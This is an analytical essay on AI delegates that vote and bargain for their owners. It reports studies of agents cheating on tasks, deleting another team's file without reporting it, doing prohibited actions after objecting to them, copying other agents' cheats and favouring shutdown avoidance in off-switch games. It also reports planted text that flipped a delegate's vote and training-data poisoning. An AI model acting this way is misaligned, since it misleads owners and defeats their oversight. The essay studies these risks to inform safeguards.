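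This method cannot detect a view that the owner always hides from her delegate. If she tells it that she welcomes immigration and gives it matching practice votes, but votes for restrictions in secret, the delegate will see no conflict between what she says and how she votes. If she doesn't want to admit her opinion even to software, she can tell the delegate not to vote on immigration and cast those votes herself.

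## What happens when the delegate acts alone

An accurate record of an owner's views helps her only if the delegate acts on it when she isn't there. In a few recent trials, agents voted, bargained or worked with nobody stepping in, and they often departed from what their owners or users wanted. Some of these failures were learning errors, and others happened because another party influenced the agent. Agents can also drift, meaning that their behaviour changes as they work without anyone intending it. An agent may also pursue an aim other than its owner's, which would be called shirking in a legislator.

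### Votes that changed with the text

Andrew Hall's delegate had voted as he would have on the proposal about Microsoft and human rights. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, he gave it the proposal again, this time with false claims about who supported it, planted for AI readers. The agent switched its recommendation to yes. Outside influence caused the reversal, rather than a learning error, because the request to Microsoft and the description of Hall's philosophy were unchanged, and the agent had already shown that it could apply that philosophy to the request.

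Hall needed about ten minutes to do this, although he noted that advanced models often detect such text and object to it. He tested one proposal on one model, Claude Opus 4.5, which is now a year old. Resistance still varies widely between models. The security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It covers attacks that plant instructions in material an agent reads. According to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3 percent chance of falling for at least one of 15 different attacks of this kind, compared with 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

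Hall's second agent imitated the advisory firm ISS. He wrote instructions based on ISS's principles, gave them to Claude Sonnet 4, and compared its recommendations with ISS's on 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right instructions, the two agreed on more than 90 percent of the proposals, disagreeing on three at most. The agent would probably do worse on new proposals, because Hall seems to have found the right instructions by trying them on these 35.

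Agreement changed noticeably when he altered the wording, for example by stressing "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability". These phrases mean different things, so some change was reasonable. But an owner might choose one of them without realising that it would decide several of her votes. If her delegate inferred more from the phrase than she meant, that would be a learning error.

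The ISS agent was harder to sway with a reframed proposal than a model without ISS's principles, which suggests that a detailed brief makes an agent less open to outside influence. Hall still reversed one recommendation. ISS had opposed a proposal for Disney to publish figures on its diversity programmes, and the agent opposed it too until Hall added a section presenting the subject as a priority for large investors. He admitted that such a section would look out of place in a real proposal.

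### Thirty delegates in a legislature

*Training AI to Govern for Us* describes how Stanford students put their delegates, which had earlier matched them on 62 percent of votes, in a simulated legislature. The delegates voted on the three shareholder proposals that had divided the class most. Each delegate started with 100 tokens, could make public statements, and could offer other delegates tokens for their votes. Accepted deals were binding, because the software recorded the promised vote whatever the delegate later said. Students could watch their own delegate's reasoning but could not redirect it or veto its decisions.

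One delegate sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least, then spent the tokens on the other two. It finished at the top of the token rankings, and the student said it had done what he would have wanted from a strategic legislator. Nobody had told it to trade across issues. Hall and his co-authors thought it might have inferred the strategy from its information about the student, or been lucky.

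Another delegate voted against its student's preferences on all three proposals, made no deals, and gave no clear reason for its votes. The student watched the log as it happened but couldn't tell what had gone wrong. Learning error could explain what looked like a complete breakdown. If a delegate gets 38 percent of votes wrong and its mistakes are independent, it has a 5.5 percent chance ($0.38^3$) of getting all three wrong. In a class of thirty, the chance that this happens to at least one delegate is about 82 percent.

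A third student's delegate switched sides on the proposal she cared about most. She suspected that she hadn't given it enough personality to defend her position under pressure from the other delegates. If she was right, the switch came from both a learning error and outside influence. The delegate hadn't learned how strongly she held her view, and the others then talked it out of that view.

Many delegates paid tokens to others that were already voting their way. This could have been sensible, since a binding deal would stop a rival from buying those votes later. But the payments didn't appear to follow any strategy, and the delegates may not have understood whose votes mattered under majority rule. If so, they lacked skill, which is different from misunderstanding their owners. The tokens were worth nothing outside the game, so these trades are weak evidence of how delegates would bargain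 over real money or laws.

Hall's earlier, longer simulation went wrong in a different way. Agents based on Claude had to divide a limited pool of tokens among competing goals, and he encouraged them to write a constitution as they went. After twelve sessions, the constitution had grown from under 200 words to almost 10,000, and the agents were spending nearly all their debating time on procedure. This was a form of drift, because nobody had asked for it.

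### What a bargaining delegate needs to know

A delegate can cast a vote using only its owner's position on a bill, but to trade votes it also needs information about how much the owner cares about each bill. Suppose Anna wants bill A to pass and bill B to fail. Passing A is worth 10 to her and stopping B is worth 2. Both bills are one vote short of passing. A voter on the other side offers to support A if she supports B. If her delegate accepts, both bills pass, and she gains 10 and loses 2.

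Beth holds the same positions, but passing A is worth 2 to her and stopping B is worth 10. The trade that left Anna 8 better off would leave Beth 8 worse off. Their delegates would have identical records of yes and no answers, so a delegate with only that record could not tell whether to accept the trade.

Numbers like these still leave out trades that an owner would refuse whatever they were offered. Beth might happily exchange a vote on parking for one on school meals but think it wrong to sell her vote on abortion. A delegate that only adds up gains and losses will sell that vote once somebody offers enough. She might also refuse to deal with a particular party, or object to buying votes at all. The delegate needs to know about these objections before it enters the chamber.

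An owner's priorities take more work to collect than her positions do. She can state her positions on ten issues in ten answers, but comparing the importance of every pair of issues would take 45 more. She could save time by dividing 100 points among the ten issues, though an issue's points might not reflect how much she cares about every bill on it. Someone who cares a lot about schools may not care about a bill on school uniforms. The Stanford students had mostly taught their delegates their own beliefs, and almost none of the delegates had information about what their students would fight for or give up.

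### A weaker delegate gets a worse deal

A delegate that knows exactly what its owner wants can still lose to a better negotiator. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded with one another for a week, with $100 each to spend, and no human could intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

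Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, in which the deals did not count. In two of these, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Opus 4.5, then its most advanced. Participants with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did.

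The participants barely noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. This sample is too small to rule out a real preference for Opus. But the participants had seen the results of all four markets before they answered, and most owners would see only their own delegate's deal.

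Haiku did worse than Opus because it was less good at bargaining, which is not one of the four causes. Nobody had tampered with it, and it had the same information about its owners. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales in the experiment, so an owner with a weak model probably can't make up for it by asking it to be tougher. In politics, the gap would matter little if delegates only cast votes, but if they negotiated over a budget, owners with cheaper models could give up more than they needed to in every round and never find out.

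One agent also made a learning error when it bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. It had predicted his taste correctly but lacked information about what he owned.

### Opinions that shift with the work

The work itself can affect the opinions an agent expresses. Hall, Imas and Nguyen studied this in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, running 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They told each agent it was a worker on a four-person team and had to summarise a technical document. For half the agents, the manager quickly accepted the work and gave clear feedback. The other half had to revise adequate work five or six times without being told what to change. The researchers also varied how the team divided its pay, whether the manager was respectful or curt, and whether poor performers might be shut down and replaced. Each agent then answered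 political questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

Agents that had done the repetitive work expressed less faith in the system's legitimacy, and the largest change was in their agreement that society needs radical restructuring. Sonnet also became more favourable to redistribution and trade unions, but the other two models did not. Pay and treatment made little difference.

The average shift was between 2 and 5 percent of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points. Measured against how much its answers normally vary, Sonnet's shift was 0.6 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. A shift of a few tenths of a point can be this large an effect if a model's answers vary little. If Sonnet moved by 0.3 points, for example, the standard deviation of its answers was only half a point. A 0.3-point shift would change a delegate's vote only on issues where its owner was already nearly undecided.

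In a smaller follow-up, the agents wrote notes for future copies of themselves. The notes described the working conditions and rarely mentioned politics. New agents read the notes before doing the easy version of the work. Those with notes from the repetitive version still expressed less faith in the system on average. The agents on Habermolt also carry written notes between discussions, and an owner who checked such notes for political errors might find nothing to correct.

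Hall, Imas and Nguyen discuss role-playing as the explanation, and don't claim that the agents had real grievances. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people complaining about tedious jobs and unfair bosses, so a model in that situation tends to write as such a person would. This is drift even if the model has no convictions. Some agents also showed signs of recognising that they were in a study, which may have affected their answers.

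None of these agents represented an owner or cast a vote. The experiment also did not test whether a file setting out an owner's views would keep a delegate's positions steady through any amount of dull work. But a political delegate's job would be repetitive, with hundreds of bills to read and amendments that keep coming back.

### What agents say and what they do

Hall, Imas and Nguyen measured what agents said, which can be a poor guide to what they do. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) compares three models' stated commitment to following a policy with their conduct under pressure. The models made a strong or absolute commitment in every run, but then broke the policy in 2.9 to 6.2 percent of runs, depending on the model. Because the commitments were so similar, they didn't help predict which runs would fail. A question about a specific situation might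 have been a better predictor, but the researchers did not try one.

Sometimes an agent objects to an action while carrying it out. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which models made substantive use of their tools in response to harmful requests. In 8.57 percent of them, the model took a harmful action and also refused or raised an ethical objection in words. The share was about 50 percent for Llama-4-Scout and 0.5 percent for Mistral-Large-2512. These figures rely on an AI judge's labels, and a low share doesn't necessarily mean a model is safer, since it can also result from doing harm without objecting.

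How a company trains a model may explain part of the gap. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026), which tests agents that have authority to make purchases, cites work by Kutasov and colleagues. They found that the usual training on chats did not work well in unfamiliar settings, whereas fine-tuning on specially written documents improved behaviour both in chats and when the model acted as an agent. The measured gap also depends on how researchers elicit a model's preferences, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues, so percentages from different studies aren't directly comparable. Even so, an owner who asks her delegate whether it will stick to her position on rent control should not rely much on its answer if it says yes.

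*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) studied models' choices instead of relying on their statements. Twenty models from ten providers chose between pairs of tasks and then had to start on the one they picked. They were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. The difference was larger in more capable models.

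The models also tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues put the effect at 310 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. With a gap that size, a model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would pick the one with the unwelcome answer about one time in seven. All 20 models also tended to avoid questions that asked for ethical judgments.

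These tendencies are the closest thing in this research to a legislator's reluctance to work. A delegate that can choose which bills to examine might pass over the dull ones, or avoid telling its owner that a bill she likes would cost her money. Either would count as pursuing another aim. The experiment doesn't show that models neglect work they have been told to do, because both options in each pair were acceptable and nobody lost anything by the choice.

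### Agents that cheat

Some agents depart from the job they were given. Gray Swan tests for reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without properly doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. The table shows how often agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, with figures from Gray Swan and Eastmoney.

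| Model | Share of runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The estimates are imprecise. Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of the best models could easily change in another round of tests. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

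Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked whether models cheated in cybersecurity tests by going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules prohibited. AISI had not prompted any model to cheat, and it treats its results as a lower bound because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. The evaluation organisation METR has catalogued cases from outside such tests. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. The catalogue can't show how common such incidents are, because it leaves out the tasks that agents carried out as intended.

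A delegate that only casts votes has little opportunity to cheat in this way, since a vote has no score to exploit. The risk grows when an owner gives it a target. If she tells it to get a housing bill passed, it might misstate her position on other matters to win support. If she tells it to agree with at least 90 percent of her practice votes, it could present each bill in a way that leads her to its own answer. Both would be failures of the last kind, in which the delegate pursues its target at the expense of what she wanted.

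### Cheating that spreads

Delegates in a legislature would see one another's statements, deals and votes, which can be enough to change how agents behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only code written to exploit the test could pass it. They were told not to write such code. Among agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 percent cheated when working alone. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of those that saw it cheated too.

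Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected nearly every attempt, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still copied it. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more in later work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of them cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared, at 39 percent compared with 32. Written notes therefore had much less effect here than in the experiment on repetitive work.

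The failure began with outside influence on the agents and ended with them pursuing another aim. It did not affect every model, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is uncertain how far the results would carry over to politics. The political equivalent would be a delegate that wins a deal by lying about its owner's position while thousands of others watch.

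### Many owners, one model

Delegates that share a model are likely to make the same mistakes even if they never see one another, and in a large electorate even a weak link between their mistakes matters. Let $p$ be the chance that a delegate votes wrongly, $n$ the number of delegates, and $\rho$ the correlation between any two delegates' mistakes, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The standard deviation of the share that vote wrongly is then

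$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)}$$

Suppose a million delegates each have a 10 percent chance of voting wrongly on a bill. If their errors are uncorrelated, the share of wrong votes will stay very close to 10 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points. If the correlation between any two delegates' errors is only 0.1, the standard deviation is 9.5 points, and adding more delegates hardly reduces it. Almost every delegate will be right on some bills, while a fifth or more will be wrong on others.

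An owner can't detect shared mistakes by testing her own delegate. In the extreme case, the model behind all the delegates misreads one bill in ten, and every delegate votes against its owner on those bills. Each owner would find that her delegate was right 90 percent of the time, as she would if the delegates' mistakes were independent. But on those bills the electorate would get the opposite of what it wanted.

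A shared model is also an attractive target. An interest group that wants to influence a legislature has to win over members one at a time, and what it takes differs for each. If millions of delegates use the same model, the group needs to find only one wording that gets the model to support its proposal. Suppose each draft has a 2 percent chance of working, independently of the others. A sponsor who privately tries 100 drafts on the model has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one that works, and that draft might then work on a large share of the delegates. The delegates' instructions would differ, which should protect some owners, as the ISS principles did in Hall's trial.

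Hall imagines campaigns in a 2028 California election testing the language of a ballot measure on the major models before they submit it. He also expects shareholder voting to become concentrated in a few AI systems, perhaps three with 80 percent of the votes. There is some precedent for this, since ISS and Glass Lewis already control more than 90 percent of the market for advice on these votes, and Hall cites research suggesting that an ISS recommendation might swing a vote by 20 percentage points. But a sponsor could test a hundred drafts of a proposal on an AI model without anyone noticing, which it couldn't do with ISS's staff.

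Attackers might also insert hidden behaviour into a model before any owner uses it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026) warns that they could do this by putting documents online for the model's developer to collect as training data, and that developers would find it very difficult to detect. CAIS also found subtle political bias in the frontier models it tested, mostly in tone and in how fully they engaged with each side. All delegates built on the same model would share its bias.

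Using several models would reduce the correlation, though perhaps by less than hoped. Wang and colleagues found that different models ranked types of question in much the same order, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between any two models. Agreement was lower for work tasks from different industries, at about 0.5 to 0.6. Wang and colleagues also cite a study by Huang and colleagues (2026) in which models' stated values were almost identical, far more alike than people's, although the models often didn't act on those values. However, models differ widely in how often they cheat, copy cheats or fall for planted text, which suggests that these failures would not affect every model at once.

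Human voters also make correlated mistakes, since millions of them may watch the same misleading advertisement. But they differ in what else they know and whom they trust, and opponents can see the advertisement and answer it. A phrase chosen for its effect on a model might look unremarkable to every human who reads it. However, a provider that discovers the problem in a shared model can correct it for all the owners at once.

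## How much freedom the owner should give it, and how to check it

An owner who can't rule out mistakes can still limit what her delegate does without asking her. She might let it vote on every bill, only on minor ones, or only after she approves its choice. Economists have studied this kind of decision since the 1970s, mostly for firms whose managers know more than the owners but want something different. The best arrangement usually lies between full freedom and none.

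### What discretion costs

Bengt Holmström set out the problem in *On The Theory of Delegation*. The principal can't pay the agent to decide well, but she can choose which decisions to allow him. Alonso and Matouschek (2004) recount in *Relational Delegation* that Holmström proved a best set of permitted decisions exists but did not work out what it looks like. Later economists worked it out for simple cases like this one.

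A council is changing its daily parking charge, and to keep things simple, one owner's delegate decides the change alone. The best change for her, $\theta$, depends on facts that only the delegate has read, such as how many drivers could take a bus. It is equally likely to be anywhere from a cut of £3 to a rise of £3. Her loss is the squared distance between $\theta$ and the change the delegate makes. If she doesn't trust the delegate and fixes the change at zero, her average loss is

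$$\frac{1}{6}\int_{-3}^{3}\theta^2\,d\theta = 3$$

A delegate with full freedom and a bias of $b$ always chooses $\theta + b$, so the owner loses $b^2$. Full freedom is therefore better than a fixed charge when $b^2$ is less than 3, or when the bias is below about 1.73. Such a delegate can be worth using even if it never chooses her best option, because it responds to facts she doesn't have.

She can do better still with a cap. If the bias is 1, she should forbid any rise above £2. When $\theta$ is below 1, which happens four times in six, the cap makes no difference and she loses 1. When $\theta$ is between 1 and 3, the delegate wants more than £2 but has to settle for £2, which is the middle of that range. Her average loss there is only 1/3, so overall it is

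$$\frac{4}{6}\times 1 + \frac{2}{6}\times\frac{1}{3} = 0.78$$

If the bias $b$ is at most 3, the best cap is $3-b$, and the owner's loss is $b^2 - 2b^3/9$. The table compares the three arrangements.

| Delegate's bias | Loss with no freedom | Loss with full freedom | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 3.00 |

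A delegate with a bias of 2 does more harm than good with full freedom, but with a cap it still removes about a quarter of the owner's loss. Alonso and Matouschek found that when the bias is small, a cap is best for almost all common distributions of the facts, and that complete freedom is never best. Many firms use such a rule, letting division managers approve projects up to a certain size and sending larger ones to their superiors.

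The theory assumes a human agent who won't give up his bias, but an owner who knew that her software aimed exactly £1 too high could tell it to aim £1 lower and lose nothing. More often she will have a rough idea of how far off it might be, but not in which direction. She can then set limits on both sides. If she allows only changes between −£2 and £2, her loss is 0.78 whether the software aims £1 too high or £1 too low, because software that aims £1 too high would never choose a change below −£2 anyway.

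A yes-or-no vote has no number to cap, so the owner would have to limit the kinds of decisions her delegate can make. She could let it vote freely on routine bills but not on constitutional amendments.

The owner could also make every decision herself and use the delegate only as an adviser. With a biased human adviser, this can be worse than giving him full freedom. Because he has a reason to exaggerate, she has to discount what he tells her, and he can't convey much. In the parking example with a bias of 1, the most he could credibly tell her is whether $\theta$ is above or below −2, and her average loss would be 1.75. A delegate that reports the facts honestly avoids this problem, even if its votes would be biased. An owner who has time to read its summaries therefore has reason to care more about their honesty than about the delegate's political leanings.

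### Owners far from the default stance

A delegate that gives 70 percent of the weight to its owner's views and the rest to the model's default stance is 0.6 points off for an owner 2 points from the default and 3 points off for an owner 10 points away. If unknown facts matter to both owners as much as in the parking example, full freedom cuts the first owner's loss from 3 to 0.36 but raises the second owner's from 3 to 9. Even the best cap on the delegate's discretion leaves the second owner no better off than allowing none. Full freedom reduces the loss only for owners within about 5.8 points of the default.

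People with unusual views should therefore give their delegates less freedom or spend more time teaching them. Either way, they save less time than people whose views are close to the model's defaults. If everyone followed this advice, citizens close to the defaults would have delegates voting on every bill, while others would have to do the work themselves or miss votes. Citizens close to the defaults would then have more influence, even though everyone had the same right to a delegate.

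Legislatures adjust discretion in a similar way when they delegate decisions to government agencies. In *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) argue that Congress delegates up to the point where the drawbacks of delegating more would outweigh the benefits. Congress delegates most on issues it handles badly itself, such as closing military bases, because members protect their own districts. Bolton and Thrower (2015) measured discretion by how much money Congress appropriated and how it restricted spending. They found that agencies got more discretion when Congress was ideologically aligned with the president.

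An owner can be more precise than Congress because she can set different limits for each issue. If she holds ordinary views on transport and unusual ones on drugs, she can leave transport bills to the delegate and decide drug bills herself. To do this she has to know the model's default views, which she could learn by asking the same questions of a copy that has no information about her.

### When to interrupt the owner

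Under Vitalik Buterin's February 2026 proposal for DAOs, a personal agent would vote for its owner, asking her only when the issue was important and it was unsure how she would vote. *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a post promoting a rival system, accepts his account of low turnout but objects that people should express their values directly. The rival system would have each participant make seven decisions a day, which could take an hour or two. Few people who now ignore DAO votes would spend that long, and their lack of attention is the problem Buterin was trying to solve.

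His rule amounts to comparing the cost of a mistake with the cost of an interruption. Let $p$ be the chance that the delegate would vote wrongly, $q$ the chance that the owner would vote wrongly if asked, $s$ the cost to her of a wrong vote, and $c$ the cost of her time. The delegate should ask when

$$(p-q)\,s > c$$

Suppose five minutes of the owner's time is worth £2 and she never makes mistakes. A delegate with a 5 percent chance of error should vote alone when a mistake would cost her £10, since the expected loss is 50p, but should ask her when a mistake would cost £100, since the expected loss is £5. Under Buterin's rule, the delegate asks only when it is unsure and the decision is important, whereas the inequality multiplies the chance of error by the cost of a mistake. On a strict reading of his rule, a delegate that is 98 percent sure would not ask, but it should ask if a mistake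 would cost £1,000, since the expected loss is £20.

The cost of a mistake is hard to define in a large electorate. If the owner's vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding a result worth £1,000 to her, a wrong vote costs her an expected 0.1p, so by this measure her delegate should never disturb her. But if a million delegates use the same model and misread the same bill, each can reach this conclusion, and together they will pass the wrong law. It would be better for each delegate to count the cost of all of them making the same mistake. They could then check with a random sample of owners rather than interrupt everyone. If the delegates expected 60 percent support and a sample of 1,000 owners gave 45 percent, the gap would be far too large to be chance, and there would be good reason to ask the rest.

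The rule depends most on the delegate knowing when it is unsure. In an example with 100 bills, a wrong vote costs £20 and asking costs £2, so the delegate should ask whenever its chance of error is above 10 percent. That chance is 45 percent on 40 of the bills and about 3 percent on the other 60, so without asking it would get about 20 wrong. The table shows what happens under three assumptions about what the delegate knows, if the owner always answers correctly.

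| What the delegate believes | Bills it asks about | Cost of asking | Cost of wrong votes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its true chance of error on each bill | 40 | £80 | £40 | £120 |
| A 20 percent chance on every bill | 100 | £200 | £0 | £200 |
| A 5 percent chance on every bill | 0 | £0 | £400 | £400 |

If a delegate's confidence is right on average but it can't tell which bills are doubtful, it asks its owner about every bill, which makes it useless. An overconfident delegate never asks, and its owner may take that as a good sign.

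Habermolt relies on this kind of self-knowledge because each agent decides whether its notes are sufficient to join a discussion. Under the instructions for writing an opinion, the agent must admit when the notes give no clear signal. But it must also avoid phrases such as "on the other hand" and make a clear claim in the first sentence, which could encourage a hesitant agent to sound certain. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys, who built the platform, call for agents that can distinguish a real basis for speaking from a guess. They regard this as unfinished work.

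### Whether the delegate should obey

A delegate that asks its owner must also decide what to do with her answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a related choice. In the game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it continue or switch it off.

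A delegate might believe there is a 70 percent chance that a yes vote is worth 10 to its owner and a 30 percent chance that it is worth -10. Voting yes immediately is worth 4 on average. If the delegate waits for her to decide and she always judges correctly, it votes yes only when that helps her, which is worth 7 on average. If she is wrong 20 percent of the time, waiting is worth 5, still better than voting immediately. The advantage disappears when she is wrong 30 percent of the time, because she is then no more reliable than the delegate.

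The agent has a reason to wait for its owner because it is uncertain. If it were certain that yes was right, it would see any intervention by its owner as a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective, so designers can't simply make an agent doubt everything. Excessive doubt was more harmful when the agent had more options.

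The result weakens when the agent has information that the human lacks. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), even an agent that shares the aims of a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. Letting the two communicate a little can make the agent defer less. A delegate that has read a 900-page bill is in roughly this position when its owner objects after reading only the title. But the argument assumes that the delegate shares her aims, which she can't confirm. A rule that lets it override her whenever it has better information would give the same power to a delegate with the wrong aims.

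Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked in *Should Robots be Obedient?* whether a robot should follow direct orders. In their model, the human knows what she wants but sometimes gives a bad order. The robot treats each order as evidence about her preferences and then does what it thinks she would prefer. They proved that if her orders are imperfect, a robot that does this well can serve her better than one that always obeys. As it learns more about her preferences, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that match them. A human who makes more mistakes eventually gains more from such a robot, but the gain takes longer to arrive because each of her orders is weaker evidence of what she wants.

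This changes if the robot's picture of her leaves out something she cares about. In simulations, a robot with such a gap obeyed too little, and sometimes left her worse off than a blindly obedient robot would have. A robot that considered irrelevant things as well as the right ones obeyed more than necessary but still did well. For example, the owner who forgot to mention schools might tell her delegate to vote against a bill that would cut schools to increase tax relief and housing. Nothing in the delegate's picture of her could explain the order, so it may conclude that she has made a mistake, when the order is its best evidence that the picture is incomplete.

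Milli and colleagues proposed a test for this. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks how often it would have followed an order if that order had been its only evidence of what its owner wants. A robot with a good picture of her preferences should nearly always have followed the order. If it often wouldn't have, it keeps obeying after the trial. With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when its picture was missing something, and equally well when the picture was complete. An owner could copy the idea by casting her own votes on the first few dozen bills and having the delegate explain each vote from its notes. She could then use the votes it can't explain to decide what to teach it.

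These results come from simulated humans with simple preferences, and a language model doesn't learn about its owner by the same mathematics. The case for disobedience also depends on the robot being unable to talk. A delegate that thinks its owner has misread a ballot can tell her, show her the sentence she misread, and then vote as she instructs. This gives her most of the benefit of its judgment without taking the decision from her. Disobedience would add something only when there is no time to warn her or she doesn't listen, and an adult who ignores a clear warning is still entitled to vote as she chooses, even if she chooses badly.

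### Choosing a faithful agent and punishing an unfaithful one

Instead of supervising each decision, a principal can try to pick an agent who already wants the right things, or threaten to punish one who doesn't. Fearon's *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999) points out that voters can use elections for both purposes, but that the two can conflict. Voters who think about the future will choose whichever candidate they expect to do better. If they believe an incumbent is basically sound, they will re-elect her even after a bad year, which weakens the threat of punishment.

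Mansbridge's selection model, like Lott's sorting argument, relies on choosing agents with the right aims. She added that if voters can also verify a candidate's reputation for honesty and competence, they need little time for supervision afterwards. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) compared selection with incentives in *Replacement and Reputation*, using a model in which some politicians always make an effort and opportunists may not. When conditions favour incentives, the threat of replacement can keep opportunists working, though in some equilibria they still shirk at times. Otherwise, the threat never fully disciplines them, and voters depend on selection instead.

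An owner can test an AI delegate on a hundred bills before it casts a vote, which gives her an advantage over voters choosing a politician. But replacing the delegate may achieve less than replacing a senator, because voters who remove a senator get a different person. If the owner deletes her delegate and sets up another on the same model, she gets a similar agent with new notes, which helps only if the old notes caused the problem. To get a different model, she has to switch products and often providers, and there are few providers.

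The owner also can't count on punishment to influence the delegate itself, so any useful sanction has to fall on the company that provides it. Customers can leave, but they first have to notice a problem. Journalists and independent testers can embarrass a provider whose delegates favor one political side. Regulators could require the provider to let auditors test the model, and courts could hold it liable for certain failures.

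Lawyers, trustees and company directors generally owe a legal duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the interests of those they act for ahead of their own and to disclose conflicts. Software can't owe anyone a legal duty, so Lavi's comparison of the AI delegate to a hired lawyer fails on this point. The duty would have to fall on the provider or the business that runs the delegate, and neither automatically owes it to the product's users. American investment advisers do owe their clients this duty when they vote the clients' shares, but the client is usually the fund as a whole, so the duty may give little protection to a saver whose own delegate misrepresents her.

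A duty of loyalty could address some of the sceptics' main worries. It could forbid a provider from training delegates to oppose bills that would make AI companies liable for harm, or a fund manager from secretly instructing them to support its corporate clients. It could also require the provider to tell owners in advance which votes or campaigns its rules exclude. It would not normally cover honest mistakes in learning an owner's views, since an agent can be loyal and still misunderstand. Those would fall under a duty of care, which requires the company to take reasonable precautions.

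A single owner would struggle to prove disloyalty, because one wrong vote looks the same whether bias or misunderstanding caused it. An auditor with records from many owners would have a better chance. If delegates were wrong on 10 percent of ordinary bills but 18 percent of bills about AI companies, and most of the extra mistakes favoured the companies, the provider would need to explain the difference. Compensating an owner would also be difficult, because one vote rarely changes the outcome. Courts can often order a disloyal trustee to give up his profit even if the client lost nothing, and a similar remedy would suit votes better than damages.

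### Police patrols and fire alarms

Selection and sanctions both depend on somebody finding out what the delegate did. As Epstein and O'Halloran explain, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways that members of Congress, with little time or expertise, could keep track of a vast bureaucracy. In police-patrol oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by collecting information or calling officials to hearings, which takes a great deal of their time. In fire-alarm oversight, they wait for the people an agency affects to complain. This takes much less of their time because interest groups watch the agencies that matter to them and are happy to report bad behaviour.

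An owner can run a patrol by reading a random sample of her delegate's votes. If the delegate is wrong on 10 percent of them, checking ten votes gives her a 65 percent chance of finding a mistake, and checking twenty gives her an 88 percent chance. If it is wrong on only 2 percent, checking ten gives her less than a 20 percent chance. Patrols are therefore a good way to catch a delegate that is often wrong, but a slow way to find rare errors, even serious ones.

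A fire alarm needs somebody else who can see the votes and cares about them. An owner's trade union would tell her if her delegate voted against a wage bill, but she might not want the union to know how she votes. The union could publish its recommendations on important bills, and a program on her own computer could compare them with her delegate's record. A program built on another company's model would be less likely to share the delegate's mistakes. The union has its own interests, so an alarm would give her a reason to check the vote but wouldn't prove that the delegate was wrong.

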